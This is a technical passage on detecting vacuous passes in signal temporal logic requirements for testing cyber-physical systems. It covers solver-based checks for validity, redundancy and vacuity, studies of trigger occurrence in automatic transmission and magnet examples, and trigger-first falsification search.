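To test this, Dokhanchi and colleagues put the formula into negation normal form, which turns every arrow into an "or" and moves every "not" inwards until it applies to a single predicate. A literal is a predicate or its negation. Every literal occurs positively in this form, so the hardest replacement to satisfy is always "false", and replacing a literal with "false" amounts to deleting it.

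They state a theorem about this vacuity test. If a formula in negation normal form contains an "or", every trace that satisfies the formula also satisfies a version with some literal deleted. If the formula contains no "or", deleting any literal makes it impossible to satisfy. The test's result would then depend only on the formula, and every passing trace of a conditional requirement would be flagged as vacuous, including the one from the best test in the campaign.

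The theorem is too strong as stated. Its proof picks one moment at which the "or" holds and deletes a literal that isn't needed then, but "always" requires the shortened formula to hold at the other moments too. For example, a trace with one request at second 0 and one acknowledgement at second 1 satisfies G[0,5](request → F[0,10] ack), but deleting either literal leaves a formula that the trace violates. Without the acknowledgement literal, the formula forbids requests, and there is one at second 0. Without the literal for "no request", it requires an acknowledgement within ten seconds of every moment up to second 5, and there is none from second 2 onwards.

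The result does hold when at least one "or" has no "always" above it, so that the trace has to satisfy it at only one moment. This is true of the pump and valve formula and of the transmission requirement from the previous section, whose arrow is under "eventually".

For a conditional under "always", the test can raise no warning, but it is still an unreliable way to detect vacuity. The formula for the levitating magnet has two literals. Deleting the trigger's literal leaves the requirement that, within two seconds after every moment between second 1 and second 37, the error begin a full second below the threshold. Deleting the response's literal leaves the requirement that the error never exceed the threshold. Suppose the magnet has settled in each of three runs, and in two of them the reference jumps from 2 to 2.5 at second 10. All three runs satisfy the original formula.

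| Run | Passes with trigger literal deleted? | Passes with response literal deleted? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference never changes | Yes | Yes |
| Jump, error back below the threshold for good at second 11 | Yes | No |
| Jump, error back below the threshold for good at second 12 | No | No |

The literal-deletion test flags the first two runs. It flags the second only because the magnet recovered quickly, even though that run tests the controller well. In the slower run, one check starts at 9.5 seconds, just before the jump. No full second below the threshold begins by 11.5 seconds, so the formula fails once the literal is deleted.

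The last column, which checks for antecedent failure, identifies the run that tested nothing. Antecedent failure means that the trigger stayed false throughout the period over which it is evaluated. Dokhanchi and colleagues use this check to find vacuous traces. They reserve literal deletion for diagnosis, since it can identify which side of an "or" made a trace pass, and a search could then target inputs that make that side false.

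### Which vacuities matter

The same question came up earlier in model checking. Beer and colleagues had an efficient algorithm for detecting vacuity in a restricted set of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended vacuity detection to more expressive logics and favoured examining each formula more closely. Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that Kupferman and Vardi did not address whether this closer examination was practical or useful.

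Vacuous passes that look harmless are easy to find. Suppose a server sends an acknowledgement every second to show that it is alive. Each request is followed by an acknowledgement, as it should be, but the acknowledgements would have come anyway. G F ack therefore holds, and the formula requiring an acknowledgement after every request passes vacuously. An engineer could reasonably think that this warning was not worth an hour's wait.

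In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) object that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that require a lot of computation, and that studies of practical use report that engineers don't regard every vacuity found as a problem. They therefore look only for temporal antecedent failure. An earlier paper, *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007), introduced this notion for specifications written as regular expressions, which describe patterns of events in order.

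The idea extends antecedent failure to conditions spread over time. Consider the requirement that if a request arrives and a grant follows at the next step, the data must be valid at the step after that. A system may produce many requests and many grants, but never a grant immediately after a request. It then satisfies the requirement without its data ever being tested. Ben-David and colleagues detect such cases using the automaton already built for the original property, a state machine that tracks how far a behaviour has progressed through the property, so the check adds negligible running time.

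In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. This claim calls for some caution, because Beer and colleagues had said much the same about vacuous passes in general, and later users disagreed. It is more plausible for the narrower notion, because a response that nothing can ever trigger is at best redundant. But the claim is about model checking and doesn't carry over to single simulations. A run in which the driver never brakes hard provides no evidence about hard braking, but it doesn't indicate a fault.

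Narrowing the definition can also hide real faults. Suppose the acknowledgement line is broken and stuck at "on". Requests arrive, so there is no antecedent failure, and an acknowledgement is always present, so the formula passes. The general definition produces the same warning here as for the server, because the formula still passes when "request" is replaced with "true". A tool that drops this warning to avoid flagging the harmless case will also miss the stuck line. The narrower definition still seems to me the right default for a falsification campaign, but only if someone inspects a few passing traces by eye.

 

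Dependence on a formula's syntax is harder to avoid. Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin (2015), in *Semantic Vacuity*, object that all existing definitions generalise antecedent failure through syntax, so rewriting a formula without changing its meaning can change the verdict. In an example from Fisman and colleagues, "grant ∨ (up U grant)" means exactly the same as "up U grant", because a grant at the start already satisfies the "until". Only the longer version is inherently vacuous, because deleting its first "grant" leaves the meaning unchanged.

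A check for antecedent failure can also give different verdicts on logically equivalent formulas. "Whenever the speed is above 100, the engine speed is above 3,000" is equivalent to "whenever the engine speed is 3,000 or less, the speed is 100 or less". If a car is parked with its engine idling, its speed never exceeds 100, so the check flags the run as vacuous for the first version. Its engine speed stays below 3,000, so the same run counts as a test of the second version. An engineer who relies on the check therefore has to make the situation that the tests are supposed to create the antecedent.

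## Checking a formula before any simulation

No simulation can violate the parked-car formula, and a program can detect this without a model of the car. Dokhanchi and colleagues built one that checks a formula for validity, then redundancy, then inherent vacuity, and returns the formula to its author at the first failure.

Each check tests whether a formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it. A solver either shows that such a trace exists or reports that none does. It can also check whether one formula implies another, because φ implies ψ exactly when no trace satisfies both φ and "not ψ". The solver considers every mathematically possible signal, including many that no real car could produce.

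### Validity

The solver receives two queries, φ and "not φ". If no trace satisfies φ, every simulation will violate it. If no trace satisfies "not φ", the formula is a tautology. For the parked-car formula, the second query is

`G[0,30]( v > 100  and  F[0,20](v ≤ 100) )`

Violating the formula is impossible, because the car would have to stay above 100 for thirty seconds and also drop to 100 or below within the first twenty. The program took 7 seconds to detect the tautology.

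A formula that fails this check does not go through the other two, because its author would learn little from them. For example, an unsatisfiable formula implies everything, so every part of it would look superfluous.

### Redundancy

A specification often joins several requirements, called conjuncts, with "and". A conjunct is redundant if the others imply it. To test a conjunct, the program negates it and uses a solver to check whether any trace satisfies the negation together with the other conjuncts. If no trace does, the conjunct is redundant.

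Take the VISPEC formula that failed to make the car stay above 100, F[0,30](v > 100) and F[0,20](v > 100). The query for the first conjunct is

`F[0,20](v > 100)  and  G[0,30](v ≤ 100)`

No trace satisfies this, so the program reports F[0,30](v > 100) as redundant. The message doesn't show the actual mistake, but it gives the author a reason to recheck the formula.

A redundant conjunct can also be harmless. In *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues point out that redundancy, unlike vacuity, doesn't in itself indicate a defect and is sometimes unavoidable.

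### Inherent vacuity

The last check looks for a literal that makes no difference in any system. The program deletes one literal at a time, as in the test on single traces, by replacing it with "false". The changed formula always implies the original, so the solver only has to settle the other direction:

`(original formula)  and  not (formula with the literal replaced by false)`

If no trace satisfies this, the two formulas are equivalent and the literal is idle. The program then shows the author the simpler version.

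### Splitting overlapping predicates

The solver that Dokhanchi and colleagues used doesn't know what a speed is. It handles propositions that are true or false and assumes that any combination of them can occur. This can hide a vacuity, as in their example

`F[0,10]( speed > 100  or  F[0,10](speed > 80) )`

The first comparison is redundant because whenever the speed is above 100 it is also above 80, so the second half of the "or" already holds. But suppose the program replaces the comparisons with *a* and *b* and passes F[0,10](*a* or F[0,10] *b*) to the solver. The solver can then find a trace in which *a* is true at some moment and *b* never is, even though no real speed can exceed 100 without exceeding 80. This trace satisfies the formula only because of *a*, so the check misses the redundancy.

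The program therefore splits overlapping predicates into disjoint pieces first. It keeps *a* for speeds above 100, introduces *c* for speeds above 80 and up to 100, and replaces *b* with "a or c". The formula becomes F[0,10](a or F[0,10](a or c)), and the solver now finds the vacuity. With many predicates, the splitting takes a lot of computation, since n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

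The same kind of overlap occurred in a formula from the VISPEC study:

`F[0,40]( (speed > 80 → F[0,20](rpm > 4000))  and  G[0,30](speed > 100) )`

The second conjunct requires a speed above 100 at the moment that satisfies the "eventually". The trigger, speed > 80, is therefore always true at that moment, so the implication has no effect. The participant had been asked for a chain of conditions, but this formula requires both events to happen.

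### Results on 87 formulas

Dokhanchi and colleagues ran the program on 87 formulas from the study.

| Check | Formulas checked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 87 | 5 |
| Redundancy | 82 | 9 |
| Inherent vacuity | 73 | 5 |

The remaining 68 passed. The program therefore flagged 19 formulas, or 22 per cent, before anyone ran a simulation. Because the program stops at the first failure, the table doesn't show how many formulas had more than one problem. The redundancy check also covered only conjunctions at the top level of a formula, so it could have missed redundancies deeper in the formula.

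Most of the study's participants had little or no experience with requirements, so the rate for practising engineers may well be lower. The 68 that passed may still be incorrect, since the program had no access to the English sentences.

### How long the checks take

Satisfiability for this kind of timed logic is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory a solver needs grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Most formulas in the study were short enough for this not to matter, but two vacuity checks took 39,618 and 17,421 seconds, or about 11 and 5 hours. In the longer check, for the formula about speed and rpm above, the solver spent more than 19,500 seconds on each of two literals. Stopping at the first idle literal would have halved the time.

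Dokhanchi and colleagues also found a shortcut, which removes all the time windows and gives the result to a much faster solver for linear temporal logic. The shortcut works in two cases:

- If the query, in negation normal form, contains "always" but no "eventually", and the untimed version is satisfiable, the timed version is satisfiable too. A condition that can hold for ever can also hold for 40 seconds.
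- If the query contains "eventually" but no "always", and the untimed version is unsatisfiable, so is the timed version. An event that can never happen can't happen within 40 seconds.

Where the shortcut applied, it was about 30 to 300 times faster. One query took 15.4 seconds with the timed solver and 0.05 seconds without the time windows. But every reported example is of the "always" type, for which the shortcut can rule out a problem with a formula but not confirm one. It couldn't have saved the eleven hours, because the formula involved there mixes both operators.

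Newer solvers work on STL directly. *STLSAT* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs three methods in parallel and uses arithmetic to compare predicates, so it doesn't need the splitting step. On nine sets of requirements from earlier work, the fastest method took less than 0.02 seconds for eight sets and 38 seconds for the ninth. The methods differed greatly in speed on a set of 37 requirements, where one finished in 0.02 seconds while the other two were still running after two minutes. These times aren't directly comparable with the eleven hours, since the formulas and computers differ and the newer solver treats time as a series of steps.

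A solver can also be wrong. Two of the people behind STLSAT had worked on an earlier one, which Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025) presented in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*. It saved time by jumping over stretches in which nothing seemed to change, and Zamponi and colleagues discovered that some jumps skipped a contradiction. Their example is

`G[0,5]( x ≥ 0  or  G[2,2](x ≥ 0) )  and  G[3,5](x < 0)`

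At step 3, x is negative, so the first conjunct requires x ≥ 0 two steps later, at step 5. The second conjunct requires x < 0 at step 5, so no trace can satisfy the formula. The old solver jumped from step 3 to step 5, moved the x ≥ 0 requirement to step 7 and reported the formula as satisfiable. All three checks can miss a faulty formula because of such an error, since they recognise one by the answer "unsatisfiable". Zamponi and colleagues wrote a correctness proof for the new solver's jumping rule and formalised it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

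### The magnet formula as an exercise

Write e for the magnet's error and T for the threshold. The levitation formula is then

`G[1,37]( e > T  →  F[0,2] G[0,1](e < T) )`

The formula passes the validity check, because an error of zero throughout satisfies it and an error of 2T throughout violates it. It contains no "and", so there is nothing to check for redundancy.

For vacuity, one might suspect the trigger. If the error is already below the threshold, the magnet seems to be where the response wants it, so perhaps the response could apply all the time. Dropping the trigger gives

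`G[1,37] F[0,2] G[0,1](e < T)`

Any trace that satisfies this shorter formula also satisfies the original. To show that the trigger matters, we need a trace that satisfies only the original. In one such trace, the error is small until 0.9 seconds after the first check, large until 2.5 seconds after it, and small from then on. The first check takes place 1 second into the simulation, so the error changes at 1.9 and 3.5 seconds of simulation time.

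1. **Original formula.** The trigger holds only between 1.9 and 3.5. From any moment in that stretch, second 3.5 is at most 1.6 seconds away, which is within the two-second deadline, and the error stays small afterwards. The trace satisfies the formula.
2. **Formula without the trigger.** The check at second 1 needs a full second of small error that begins somewhere between seconds 1 and 3. A stretch that begins at second 1 runs into the large error at 1.9. Every later start up to second 3 also overlaps the large error. The trace violates the formula.

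The shorter formula is therefore strictly stronger, so the trigger affects what the original formula requires. The response does too, because replacing it with "false" would forbid any large error, and this trace has one. The magnet formula passes all three checks.

The transmission formula, F[0,10](v ≥ 80 → G[0,30](ω ≤ 4500)), also passes the redundancy check, even though no run that starts from rest can violate it. It passes because the check also covers cars that start at 90, and for those both halves of the formula matter. An engineer can fix this by adding the starting condition, v = 0 at second 0, as another conjunct. The check then searches for a trace in which the speed is 0 at second 0 and at least 80 throughout the first ten seconds. No such trace exists, so the solver reports the transmission requirement as redundant.

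### Requirements that disable each other

A second requirement can have the same effect as that starting condition. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) gives an example with a button and an assistance function. Under one requirement, if someone holds the button for more than 5 seconds, the function must not then stay off for more than 10 seconds. Under another, nobody ever holds the button for more than 3 seconds. A system can satisfy both, so the set is consistent, but the button is then never held long enough for the first requirement to apply.

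One way to find requirements that others make vacuous is to turn each requirement into an automaton that tracks how close a behaviour has come to violating it, then run all the automata together. If no permitted behaviour can reach the last stage before violating a requirement, the other requirements have made it vacuous.

They applied the method to more than 200 requirements for ten software components at Bosch, all of which had already been informally reviewed. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, one had a single vacuous requirement, and the check ran out of memory on the other. The vacuous requirement applied when the accelerator pedal was at 0 and the driver was braking. More than 60 requirements earlier, the specification gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100". The formal version excluded the endpoints, so the pedal could never be at 0. Finding and fixing the problem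 took about half an hour.

Post and Hoenicke (2012), in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, extended the work to 16 sets of requirements from Bosch and added a check for conflicting deadlines, which Post, Hoenicke and Podelski had introduced in *rt-Inconsistency*. Suppose that under one requirement, infrared lamps must come on within 10 seconds of the start of a test request, and under another, they must stay off until at least 6 seconds after the request ends. A brief request causes no conflict. But if the request lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps must be on by second 14 and off until second 16. A controller can obey every requirement until second 14 and then have no permitted move left.

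| Check | Sets that passed | Sets that failed | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Vacuity | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Conflicting deadlines | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The single vacuity is the accelerator pedal case again. Post and Hoenicke think the count may be low because reviewers had already removed the others. Their reason is that the Bosch engineers believed vacuity does occur in practice. Reviewers had not removed the conflicting deadlines, which turned up even in the three smallest sets, with nine or ten requirements each. Repairs took up to ten rounds. In one set of ten requirements, the team deleted two, changed five and added seven.

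Each requirement took two to three minutes to write in a restricted form of English that software could translate, and the longest check took about an hour and a half. This seems like little effort for safety-critical software, although the results come from one company and the method ran out of memory on two of the larger sets of requirements. In *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, later work from the same university and company, Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues note that how much effort to spend depends on how expensive a defect would be to fix.

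Contradictions can be just as hard to see as vacuities. Zamponi and colleagues describe an irrigation controller with two requirements on the water flow f:

- `G[0,100] F[10,40](f ≥ 50)`: from every moment, a strong flow must occur between 10 and 40 time units later.
- `G[0,120]( f ≥ 50 → F[0,10] G[0,30](f < 5) )`: after a strong flow, the water must soon drop to a trickle and stay there for 30 time units.

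If the trickle begins at time 20, it lasts until at least time 50. But the first requirement, checked at time 10, is met only if there is a strong flow between times 20 and 50. The same conflict occurs no matter when the first trickle begins, so no controller can satisfy both requirements. Changing the 40 to 41 would fix this, since a short burst every 32 time units would then meet both. STLSAT finds the contradiction in under a second and identifies the two requirements responsible.

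A falsification campaign would also expose the irrigation problem, but an engineer might then spend days looking for the fault in the controller. A campaign that kept the accelerator pedal within its formal range could never have shown that the pedal requirement was vacuous.

### Wrong formulas that pass

None of these checks compares a formula with what its author wanted. The magnet formula passes them with a coefficient of 0.03 or 0.04, although the controller violates one version far more readily than the other.

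Following the program's advice can even make a specification worse. The VISPEC participant who required the speed to stay above 100 for 40 seconds had written

`G[0,40](v > 100)  and  G[0,40] F[0,10](v > 100)`

The second conjunct correctly formalizes the sentence, and only the first is a mistake. Because the first implies the second, the program reported the second as redundant. If the participant had deleted the second conjunct, the remaining formula, G[0,40](v > 100), would have passed every check.

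## Checking recorded traces for triggers that never occurred

The magnet formula passes every check a solver can make, but its trigger may still never occur during a campaign, and only the recorded traces can show whether it did. Dokhanchi and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a formula and a trace and lists the implications whose trigger never occurred. An engineer can run it on the traces a campaign has already produced, without new simulations.

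### The algorithm

The *effective interval* of a subformula is the period when its truth can change the verdict on the whole formula. The magnet formula compares the error with the threshold from second 1 to second 37. If the reference first jumps at second 38, the error exceeds the threshold, but this trigger comes too late to affect the verdict.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. It gives the whole formula the interval [0,0], because the verdict on a trace is the formula's value at time 0.
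2. It works down through the formula. "Not", "and", "or" and the implication arrow pass their interval on unchanged. An "always" or "eventually" with window [a,b] turns the interval [l,u] into [l + a, u + b] for the part inside it.
3. For each implication, it takes the trigger's interval I and forms the formula G_I(¬trigger), which means that the trigger never occurs in that interval.
4. It monitors this new formula on the trace. If the trace satisfies it, the implication goes on the list.

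A trace counts as non-vacuous if its list of triggers that never occurred is empty. For this check, the formula must keep its implication arrows, because rewriting them with "or" would remove the only marker of which parts are triggers.

Dokhanchi and colleagues illustrate the intervals with one implication inside another:

`G[1,2]( F[3,5] b  →  G[4,6]( c → F[0,2] d ) )`

The outer trigger is F[3,5] b. Only the first "always" stands above it, so its interval is [0 + 1, 0 + 2] = [1,2]. The inner trigger is c, which also has the second "always" above it, so its interval is [1 + 4, 2 + 6] = [5,8]. The two formulas to monitor are

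`G[1,2] ¬F[3,5] b    and    G[5,8] ¬c`

The first means that b is false from second 4 to second 7, because those are the times three to five seconds after some point in the interval [1,2].

With nested implications, the algorithm can miss a vacuous pass. Suppose b is true only up to second 4.2 and c is true only around second 7.5. Both triggers occur in their intervals, so the list is empty. But the outer trigger holds only from second 1 to second 1.2, so the inner "always" extends no later than second 7.2. By the time c occurs, the formula no longer requires d, so the trace never tests the response.

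### The transmission experiment

Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the algorithm to their four requirements for a car's automatic transmission. They generated the runs, each 30 seconds long, with the falsification toolbox S-TaLiRo. The model and requirements are based on a benchmark from Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015), *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*. In that benchmark, the car starts at rest and the search controls only the throttle and the brake.

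| Requirement | Trigger | Runs without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds | Second gear now, first gear within 0.04 seconds | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| 2. No shift out of first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it | Another gear now, first gear within 0.04 seconds | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| 3. If the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm, the car does not exceed 85 in the first 10 seconds | Engine at or below 4,500 rpm for all 30 seconds | 97 of 307 |
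| 4. Engine speed stays low once the car reaches 80 | Speed of at least 80 in the first 10 seconds | 1,996 of 2,000 |

Another version of the paper gives 60 of 214 for the third requirement, a similar share. It also prints the fourth trigger as v ≤ 80, but a car at rest meets that condition immediately, so the count of 1,996 makes sense only with v ≥ 80.

The first two triggers are the same event. The gearbox in this model changes one gear at a time, so it can shift into first only from second. To produce this event, the car has to reach second gear, then slow down and stay slow long enough for the controller to downshift. An input that mostly accelerates won't do this. Hoxha and colleagues say that requirements about gear sequences are generally harder to test because gear changes lag behind changes in speed and the shifting thresholds change during the run.

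The fourth trigger presumably needs an almost fully open throttle and very little braking for most of ten seconds, and few inputs combine the two. Gentle driving, by contrast, produces the third trigger, which occurs unless the engine exceeds 4,500 rpm. The third trigger also has far fewer runs, perhaps because those searches found violations and stopped early.

The counts matter because checking for antecedent failure across the whole test suite, as Ball and Kupferman do, would have missed the problem. That check gives a warning only if no run produces the trigger, and eleven runs produced the first requirement's trigger.

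### How much evidence is left

Suppose all 2,000 runs for the first requirement had passed, and that each was an independent random draw. Let p be the probability that a run violates the formula. The probability that n runs all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For n = 2,000 this gives p = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent, which sounds reassuring.

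But 1,989 of the runs could not have violated the formula, because the gearbox never shifted down into first. The other 11 are random draws from the runs in which it did. Using n = 11 in the same equation bounds the probability of a violation *given that the trigger occurs*:

`1 − 0.05^(1/11) = 0.24`

The campaign's results are therefore consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with the transmission failing in up to 24 per cent of the runs that contain such a downshift. If it failed in one such run in ten, it would still have a 31 per cent chance of passing all eleven (0.9¹¹ = 0.31).

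The two bounds are consistent. A violation requires a downshift, which occurred in 0.55 per cent of the runs, and 24 per cent of 0.55 per cent is about 0.13 per cent, close to the first bound. The first bound is low mainly because the tests rarely included a downshift. A car in town shifts down almost every time it stops, so the 24 per cent figure is much more relevant to it.

Lowering the conditional bound to 1 per cent would take 299 triggered runs without a violation, or about 54,000 simulations at this experiment's trigger rate. The second requirement had only six triggered runs, so its bound is 39 per cent. The third had 210, which would give a bound of 1.4 per cent if all passed. The requirement with the fewest simulations overall would then have by far the most evidence about its response.

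These figures illustrate the problem but don't certify anything, because a guided search doesn't draw its inputs independently. Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP Falsification results*, used S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing, cross-entropy optimisation and uniform random sampling. Only uniform random sampling chooses each input without regard to earlier scores. With the other two, the eleven triggered runs could be nearly identical, and would then be weaker evidence than eleven independent runs. The search could also have been moving towards a violation, in which case a clean result would be stronger evidence.

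The calculation also assumes that the eleven runs passed, which the paper doesn't report. They can't have passed the first requirement as printed. Its response, G[0,2.5](not in second gear), covers the moment of the trigger, when the car is in second gear, so every run with the trigger violates the formula. The paper's closed bracket at 0 is probably a slip, since Hoxha and colleagues' version starts the window just after the trigger. The solver's check for inherent vacuity would catch the error, because replacing the response with "false" leaves the meaning of the printed formula unchanged.

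### What an empty list can hide

One brief trigger is enough to make a trace count as non-vacuous. Suppose the reference never changes during a run, but the magnet takes 1.1 seconds to settle at the start. The error is still above the threshold at second 1, so the trigger occurs for a tenth of a second without any step in the reference, and the list is empty. One remedy is a stricter trigger that must become true and stay true for a minimum time. Simulink Test, a commercial testing tool, has a template for such triggers, as MathWorks' *Logical and Temporal Assessment Syntax* explains.

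A late trigger causes a different problem, because the recording may end before the response is due. Under Dokhanchi and colleagues' definitions, an operator's window covers only the recorded part of a trace, so an "always" response passes if nothing goes wrong before the recording stops. Their first two transmission formulas avoid this by ignoring triggers after second 27.5, which leaves room for a response of 2.5 seconds. The fourth formula doesn't avoid it, because when a car reaches 80 at second 9, only 21 seconds of recording remain for a response that covers 30.

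Simulink Test does not report a pass in such cases. In MathWorks' *Why are my temporal assessments returning "untested"*, a user asks about a condition with a ten-second limit that starts at second 8 of a run. The simulation stops at second 15, three seconds before the limit expires, so the tool reports "untested". The suggested fixes are to lengthen the run or make the trigger occur sooner.

The arrow's position in a formula can also cause the algorithm to misclassify runs. The fourth transmission formula has its arrow under "eventually", so the four runs that reached 80 passed vacuously, for the same reason as the other 1,996, but the algorithm counts them as non-vacuous.

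Some formulas express a condition without using an implication arrow. Hoxha and colleagues write the third requirement as "not (the car exceeds the speed limit early and the engine speed stays low throughout)". This is logically equivalent to the version with an arrow, but an algorithm that looks for implications would find no trigger in it.

*Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that works on formulas of any form. The engineer declares which signals are the system's inputs and which are its outputs, and software computes two numbers for each trace. *Output robustness* is the margin measured on the outputs alone, with the inputs held fixed. It is infinite if the test finds that no change in the outputs could alter the verdict. *Input vacuity* is positive if the inputs alone guarantee a pass, and a larger value means that the inputs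 would have to change more before the outputs could matter.

One example is an engine controller that must keep the air-fuel ratio within 1 per cent of 14.7 for two seconds after the accelerator pedal moves by more than 10 degrees. In one run, each pedal movement is 9.95 degrees, so the requirement never applies. Input vacuity is 0.05, the amount by which the movement fell short of 10 degrees, and output robustness is infinite because the formula places no limit on the ratio. Ordinary robustness is 0.08, the distance between the ratio's peak of 14.767 and the upper limit. An engineer could easily mistake this for the margin of a controller that had passed a test.

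This test wouldn't have helped with the transmission. Its formulas mention only outputs (gear, speed and engine speed), not the throttle or brake inputs, so input vacuity is always zero. The magnet's trigger compares an input with an output, and again no reference signal guarantees a pass by itself. Ferrère and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as complementary to the check for antecedent failure.

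### Keeping count in practice

Simulink Test also shows vacuity moment by moment. Rajhans, Mavrommati and colleagues (2021), in *Specification and Runtime Verification of Temporal Assessments in Simulink*, describe a display that marks each moment of a run as "pass", "fail" or, when the trigger is false, "untested". They chose the "untested" label because practitioners found it unintuitive to see such moments marked as passes. For a run of the magnet with one step, the display would be mostly "untested", with a short stretch of "pass" after the step.

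Counting triggers requires a rule for what counts as one. If the magnet's error stays above the threshold for a second while the simulator records a hundred samples, the trigger is true at a hundred moments, but the controller has handled only one step. Counting only the moments when the trigger *becomes* true avoids counting that step a hundred times. Simulink Test offers this kind of trigger, and the results in MathWorks' *Test Traffic Light Using Logical and Temporal Assessments* list four failures, one for each time the trigger became true.

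Chip designers have kept similar counts for years. Many write requirements as assertions in SystemVerilog, a language for designing and checking hardware. According to SystemVerilog.us, the coverage results for a property include the numbers of attempts, successes and vacuous successes. A programming interface described on Verification Academy, a site for verification engineers, returns separate counts of attempts, non-vacuous successes, vacuous successes and failures. A falsification tool already has the traces, so it could report the same four counts for each formula with almost no extra computation.

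Such counts depend on the tool's settings. In the Verification Academy discussion *Conditional Statement in Assertion Property*, engineers explain that tools usually omit vacuous passes or list them separately, but one user suspected that their tool was including them in its coverage figures. Another contributor points out that a SystemVerilog "case" property passes vacuously when none of its cases matches, even though it contains no explicit implication.

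Hardware engineers also write cover properties, which succeed only when a given sequence of events has occurred. YosysHQ's *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions* recommends using one to get an example run in which a communication link goes through all its states. It also describes a case in which one side of a connection offers data and the other is never ready to receive it. A property about the responses passes vacuously because no exchange takes place. A second property, which requires the receiver to become ready within a fixed number of clock cycles, fails and exposes the deadlock.

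## How the search treats a formula's trigger

In the transmission experiment, the trigger, a shift down into first gear, occurred in only 11 of 2,000 runs. A search guided by robustness should reach the trigger more often by steering towards it, but that depends on what the robustness score measures before the trigger occurs.

### The score of a conditional formula

Under the robustness rules given earlier, "always, if a then b", or G(a → b), has the score

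`ρ = min over t of max( −ρ(a, t), ρ(b, t) )`

While the trigger is false, −ρ(a, t) measures how far it is from becoming true. ρ(b, t) is the margin of the response. A violation requires both terms to be negative at the same moment, but the score is the value of only one term at one moment of the run.

Suppose a car's engine speed ω must stay below 3,500 rpm in fourth gear. The formula is G(gear > 3.5 → ω < 3500). The threshold of 3.5 lies between third and fourth gear, so the gear comparison has a margin on both sides. In third gear, the car is 0.5 away from satisfying the trigger.

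| Run | Distance from trigger | Margin of response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Never leaves third gear, peaks at 3,000 rpm | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| B. Never leaves third gear, peaks at 3,600 | 0.5 | −100 | 0.5 |
| C. Never leaves third gear, peaks at 4,500 | 0.5 | −1,000 | 0.5 |
| D. Reaches 3,600 in third gear, then 3,490 in fourth | 0.5 | −100 | 0.5 |
| E. Reaches 3,600 in fourth gear | −0.5 | −100 | −0.5 |

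Each row shows the moment that sets the score. The score drops by almost 500 from run A to run B because the engine revs higher in a gear that the requirement doesn't cover. Runs B, C and D have the same score, so the score doesn't guide an optimiser towards D, even though D came within 10 rpm of a violation and the other two never tested the response.

This happens because the score compares gears directly with revolutions per minute, counting one gear as much as 1 rpm. The same kind of comparison can also hide how bad a violation is. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger holds by 3.69 and the engine speed is 114.86 above its limit, but the score is only −3.69. A few samples earlier, the engine speed was 10 above the limit and the score was −2.24. Both scores come entirely from the trigger.

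Robustness can also mislead an optimiser for reasons unrelated to triggers, for example when the score falls in the direction away from the violations.

### Searching for the trigger first

*Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2017) proposes one remedy, which is to split the search into two stages. The first stage looks for an opening stretch of input that makes the trigger occur. The second varies the rest of the input to make the response fail.

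Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, tried this on Toyota's model of air-fuel control in an engine. The relative error in the air-fuel ratio must stay under 0.008 from one to five seconds after the throttle jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or the reverse. The first stage was meant to produce the jump in the first half of the 50-second simulation, to leave time for a violation. They ran each method 50 times, with 100 tests per run.

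| Method | Uniform sampling | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary falsification | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Trigger first | 9 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Single pulse that always triggers | – | 4 of 50 |

Chance could easily explain the change from 7 to 9, but not the change from 9 to 29. In the last row, every input was a single throttle pulse, so every test included the trigger and simulated annealing chose only the timing and the levels. This search succeeded less often than the ordinary one, and the researchers concluded that the main difficulty was the response.

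The pulse experiment shows that triggering alone isn't enough, but it is a poor measure of how much triggering matters because it also excluded every input with more than one pulse. Dokhanchi and colleagues note that more frequent throttle changes make violations easier to find. The trigger-first search still allowed inputs with more than one pulse.

They had also lowered the error bound to 0.008 "to make falsification feasible." The two counterexamples they print have robustness of about −0.00006 and −0.00004, so the error exceeded the bound by less than 1 per cent, and both runs would pass with a bound of 0.0081. The success counts therefore compare search methods on a problem tuned to be hard but solvable. The success counts don't show that the engine controller is defective, since the bound is stricter than the original.

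### Building the trigger into the inputs

Prabhu and Savaliya, in *Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification*, also put the trigger into every input, but let the throttle vary more around it. Their trigger is a jump that takes 0.05 seconds. Many tools draw straight lines between evenly spaced control points. To produce such a jump, the points would have to be 0.05 seconds apart, so a 50-second run would need about 1,000 control points.

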